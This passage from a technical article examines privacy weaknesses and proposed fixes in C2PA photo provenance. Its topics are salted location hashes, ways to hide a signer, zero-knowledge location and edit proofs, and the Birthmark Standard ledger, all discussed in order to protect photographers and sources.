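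Confirming a suspected location is much easier. A circle of 50 m radius around a suspected building contains only about 30,000 pairs of coordinates. Even if the time of day is unknown, one card could test them all in about three seconds.

The usual defence is a salt, a random value that the software includes when it computes the hash. The investigator would have to guess the salt as well, and 16 random bytes have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. C2PA has supported salts since 2022 and specifies a length of 16 or 32 bytes, but it does not require them. Under the specification, the field for a salt "can be present". Adobe's toolkit, *c2pa 0.84.0*, includes a generator that produces 16 random bytes by default, but a camera or editing program built on the toolkit may not use it.

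A salt helps only if redaction removes it along with the location. C2PA stores the salt in the assertion's description box, next to the label. It lets software redact an assertion either by deleting it entirely or by keeping the labelled container and replacing only the contents. The redaction rules do not mention the salt. If a program replaces only the contents and leaves the description box unchanged, the salt stays in the file and the search takes 30 seconds again.

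An editor can ask a technical colleague to look for the salt, which has the box type `c2sh`. It should be in the location assertion of the original file and gone from the redacted one. If the original has no salt, or the redacted file still has it, the agency should remove the phone's manifest altogether.

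## Hiding the signer and proving facts about hidden data

An agency that keeps the phone's manifest must also keep the signing certificate. C2PA accepts only X.509 certificates, the format that secure websites use. Each certificate contains a serial number and a public key, and either can identify a signer almost as well as a name.

Suppose our photographer posts holiday pictures under a real name and later releases the apartment-block picture anonymously. If the phone signed both with the same certificate, anyone who compares the files can tell that they came from the same phone, which is called linkability. The certificate authority that issued the certificate can recognise it in any file, and can identify the photographer if its records connect the certificate to an account or a device.

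### Four ways to hide a signer

Paquin compares four strategies. The table covers only what the signature reveals. A location or a rare tool recorded elsewhere in the manifest could still identify the signer.

| Strategy | Can viewers link the files? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with C2PA now? | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes | A pseudonymous artist |
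| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes | Someone who posts both openly and anonymously |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No | An agency photographer |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly | A whistleblower, or a newsroom protecting a source |

An anonymous artist like Banksy may want people to recognise that each new work comes from the same person. The artist can create their own certificate, sign every work with it and publish it on a website for viewers to compare. This avoids revealing the artist's identity to a certificate authority, but C2PA viewers may mark the signature as untrusted because no authority vouches for it. If any signed file reveals the artist's name, the shared certificate also links that name to all the other works.

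One-use certificates prevent that kind of linking. In an earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, Paquin thought they would be hard to deploy because signing software would have to manage many keys. Google has since deployed them on the Pixel 10, whose camera app adds Content Credentials to every photo. According to Google (2025), the phone signs each photo with a new key and certificate that it never reuses.

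Google's server has to check each request for a certificate, or forgers could get certificates too. The phone's security hardware proves that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure device, without identifying the user. Requiring users to log in would have created a record linking them to their certificates. Google says its certificate authority also doesn't log information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.

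Google concludes that nobody, including Google, can use Content Credentials to link a user's images. Paquin disagrees about the issuer, in this case Google, because an issuer can always recognise a certificate it issued. Other viewers see unrelated keys, so the cryptography prevents them from linking a photographer's images. Protection from Google depends partly on its logging policy, which it could change by choice or under a government order.

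The Pixel can also sign its own timestamps offline, which avoids a request to a time-stamping server. If the phone used the same timestamp key for many photos, that key would link them, so anyone testing the phone should compare the timestamp certificates in two photos as well as the signing certificates.

BBS signatures would protect a photographer from the issuer too. An issuer, such as a news agency, signs a list of facts about the photographer, such as name, employer and role. For each photo, the photographer's software uses this signature to create a new proof that reveals only the chosen facts. The agency can then show that one of its photographers took the picture without being able to tell which one, so a government can't force it to reveal the name. This works only if the anonymity set, the group of photographers who could have taken the picture, is large enough. An agency with only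 two photographers in the city would give them little protection.

C2PA would have to change its specification before anyone could sign a manifest with BBS. Even with a BBS credential added as an identity assertion, the manifest would still need an ordinary, linkable signature. Paquin has built a prototype, but it uses only a toy credential.

The fourth strategy is to sign content with an ordinary signature and then hide the signature. For example, a whistleblower might sign a recording with a certificate from their employer. Software then replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The proof shows that nobody has changed the recording, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the software made the proof. If the proof names the employer's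 authority, listeners know that someone with a company certificate signed the recording, but even the employer can't tell who signed it.

The whistleblower should do this before sending the file to anyone, because the original still contains the certificate. A newsroom could do it for a source, but it would see the certificate. Paquin's prototype works with ordinary X.509 signatures, so cameras and apps would not need new keys. But the anonymised manifest uses a non-standard signature algorithm and a custom assertion, so current viewers can't check it.

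A C2PA version would also need to limit what the proof makes public. *zk-X509* (2026), a similar design for proving identity on blockchains, reveals the certificate's expiry time, which could be unusual enough to identify the certificate. It also reveals a "nullifier", a code derived from the certificate to help stop one person from posing as many. If software attached the same code to every photo, the photos would be linkable again.

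### Proving a photo's approximate location

Hiding the signer does nothing about the GPS reading, and redacting the reading removes useful evidence. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, propose a compromise they call soft redaction. Suppose the agency wants to show that the apartment-block picture comes from within 50 km of a certain town:

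1. The agency's software reads the coordinates in the phone's signed manifest.
2. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that the coordinates are within 50 km of the town centre.
3. It redacts the location assertion in the usual way, which leaves the assertion's hash in the phone's claim.
4. It adds the proof to a new update manifest.

The proof has to calculate a distance on a curved Earth. The standard method, the haversine formula, first calculates

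a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the two points, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The distance is 2r × arcsin(√a), where r is the Earth's radius. A larger a always means a larger distance, so the proof can skip the last step and check only that a is no more than sin²(R/2r), where R is the radius of the circle. For a 50 km circle, this limit is about 0.0000154.

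Zero-knowledge proofs handle addition and multiplication well, but sines and cosines take a lot of computation. Awan and Collomosse therefore replace them with polynomials that approximate them. The whole check then takes 334 constraints, which are small equations that the hidden numbers must satisfy.

In a test with 100 randomly generated manifests, a MacBook took an average of 0.64 seconds to make each proof and 0.222 seconds to check it. Each proof is 768 bytes, far smaller than a photo. The polynomials' 99th-percentile distance error was 36 m at city scale, which matters little in a circle 100 km across, and 7.6 km at continental scale. A simpler formula that treats the Earth as flat had an error of only 0.2 m at city scale. Awan and Collomosse built a version with 73 constraints, which a newsroom could use if it needs only city-sized circles.

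### Whether the proof covers the signed location

A reader needs to know that the location in the proof is the one the phone signed. Awan and Collomosse say that the hash left in the phone's claim links the two, but their formal definition of the proof does not require the location to match that hash. It only requires the editor to know a location that is inside the circle and matches a new "commitment", a sealed value that the editor creates. A dishonest editor could therefore choose any point inside the circle, seal it, and produce a valid proof for a photo taken somewhere else.

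The prototype's low number of constraints also suggests that the connection is missing. C2PA commonly uses the hash function SHA-256, which processes data in 64-byte blocks, and checking one block inside a proof typically takes more than 20,000 constraints. A 300-byte location assertion would need five blocks, or more than 100,000 constraints, whereas the prototype has 334.

Without the connection, readers have to trust the editor who signs the update manifest. If they do, the zero-knowledge proof as defined adds very little, because the agency could write "within 50 km of the town" in an ordinary signed assertion.

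There are two plausible ways to fix this. The proof could check the SHA-256 hash and show that the coordinates come from the right field in the assertion. That would work with existing cameras, but making the proof would take longer. Or the camera could create the commitment and sign it when it takes the photo, which would keep the proof small but require changes to cameras. In both cases, the original assertion would still need a salt. Otherwise, an investigator could try locations inside the published circle until one matched the hash.

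C2PA also has no standard assertion for zero-knowledge proofs, so the prototype stores its proof in a custom assertion, which ordinary viewers can't check.

### Finding a location by asking repeatedly

Awan and Collomosse acknowledge another weakness, which appears if a service stores the hidden location and answers any distance question about it. Suppose an attacker knows that the photo comes from within 50 km of the town, an area of about 7,854 km². The attacker asks whether it comes from within 35.4 km, a circle with half that area. Either answer rules out half the area. The service can't prove a false statement, but the attacker can infer from its refusal that the answer is no.

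The attacker can keep choosing circles that cut the remaining area in half:

| Answers | Area left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,854 km² |
| 5 | 245 km² |
| 10 | 7.7 km² |
| 15 | 24 hectares |
| 20 | 0.75 hectares |

No strategy can guarantee faster progress than halving the remaining area with each answer, but that is fast enough. At 0.64 seconds per proof, 20 answers would take about 13 seconds and leave an area roughly the size of a football pitch.

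A limit on questions about the photo helps only if it applies to the combined total from all readers. If each reader can ask five questions, four readers working together can ask 20. It is safer for the agency to choose one region before publication, attach one proof and answer no more questions.

Even then, a second agency might publish a different proof for the same photo. If both agencies use circles with a 50 km radius and the centres are 90 km apart, the photo must come from the overlap, which is only about 294 km². Publishers could prevent this by choosing from a shared list of fixed regions that don't overlap, each with enough people who could have taken the photo. Districts would work better than circles, which can't cover a map without overlapping. But the prototype can prove only distances, so it can't yet show that a photo came from a particular district.

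Another of Awan and Collomosse's applications does need a service that keeps answering requests. It checks manifests that readers recover through a watermark, since a forger may have moved the watermark from another photo. The reader's software sends a fingerprint of the photo, and the service proves that this fingerprint is close to a hidden reference fingerprint. The best of four fingerprint methods rejected all 2,000 simulated forgeries. Repeated guessing is less practical here because each fingerprint contains hundreds of numbers, but the operator could still log which photos people check.

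### Proving that an edit is honest

When someone crops a photo or hides a face, the picture no longer matches the hash the camera signed, so under C2PA readers have to trust the editing program that signs the new version. Datta, Chen and Boneh propose an alternative in *VerITAS* (2024). The editor publishes the edited photo with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from a camera-signed original through a permitted edit, such as a crop. Readers can check this proof without seeing the original.

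The hardest part is proving that the hidden original has the hash the camera signed. A 30-megapixel photo contains about 90 MB of pixel data, and checking SHA-256 on that much data inside a proof is far too slow, so VerITAS needs cameras to use a different hash, built from simpler arithmetic. Even with this hash, in the version of VerITAS whose proofs readers can check quickly, generating the hash proof for one photo took about an hour on a large server, at an estimated cost of $2.42. Proving an edit added up to $0.09.

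Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, made the process practical on a laptop with 36 GB of memory, where VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels. They also tested two other systems, VIMz and TilesProof-MT. These are the results for cropping a 33-megapixel photo to half its size:

| System | Time to make the proof | Memory used | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
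| HyperVerITAS | 7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

HyperVerITAS is the fastest for the editor, but its proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed photo. A news site would probably prefer VIMz, because the editor makes the proof only once, while thousands of readers may need to download and check it. Another version of HyperVerITAS produces proofs of about 55 KB, but on the laptop it could handle only photos of up to 8 megapixels.

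With these systems, an editor can hide a face near the edge of a photo by cropping it out, because the proof reveals nothing about the missing pixels. Hiding a face in the middle is harder. VerITAS can prove that an editor blurred part of a photo, and it keeps the rounding errors secret so that nobody can use them to recover detail. But its blur averages only a 3-by-3 block of pixels, which would barely disguise a face hundreds of pixels wide.

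Blacking out the face would be much safer. Greiner and colleagues describe how to prove this edit, which multiplies the hidden pixels by zero and adds the replacement colour, but their software so far supports only cropping and conversion to greyscale. They also found a privacy leak in VerITAS's greyscale proofs, which publish the rounding error for each pixel. A reader could combine these errors with the grey picture to reconstruct much of the original.

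Both systems leave the camera's public key visible, so neither hides which camera took the photo. HyperVerITAS also publishes the original photo's hash and signature, so someone who seized the camera could hash its stored photos and look for a match. Datta and colleagues suggest moving the key and signature into the hidden part of the proof, but they have not built this. For now, the main obstacle to both systems is that cameras would have to sign a different hash and viewers would need software to check the new proofs.

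### Storing the record outside the file

In *The Birthmark Standard*, Ryan (2026) proposes a system that needs no manifest in the photo. The camera sends a hash of the photo to a submission server, which adds it to a public ledger run by groups such as fact-checkers and press freedom organisations. Anyone who has the photo can compute its hash and look it up.

The camera also sends an encrypted fingerprint of its sensor to prove that it is genuine. The submission server sees the picture's hash but can't decrypt the fingerprint. The manufacturer can decrypt it but, according to Ryan, never receives the hash. At least 1,000 cameras share each encryption key, so the key alone doesn't identify a camera.

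A manufacturer that kept the requests it received could connect a camera to a picture without access to a submission server, although Ryan claims it can't. The manufacturer receives and signs a hash of the whole record, whose contents later appear on the public ledger. It could hash each public record, find the match and learn which sensor took the picture. The shared encryption keys don't prevent this, because the manufacturer decrypts the fingerprint of one particular camera.

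Ryan's argument for the claim doesn't count the record hash among the information the manufacturer receives. The design's rules require the manufacturer to keep no log of device identifiers and to store sensor fingerprints separately from serial numbers. As with the Pixel, the photographer has to trust the company to comply. Salting the record's hash and never publishing the salt would prevent matching records by their hashes.

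The submission servers could also link pictures, because they check a certificate for the camera's own public key. The optional location hash is weaker than Ryan suggests. The camera stores the salt in the photo's metadata, so anyone with the full file can still guess the location.

A more basic problem is that the ledger stores an exact hash of the pixels. Social media platforms usually change some pixels when they recompress a photo, so the new hash won't match. Ryan's claim that records survive compression therefore usually holds only if somebody registers the new version. Ryan has built a prototype with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, but the speeds given for a million photos a day are projections. The full system would also need camera makers to check requests and a coalition of organisations to run the ledger.
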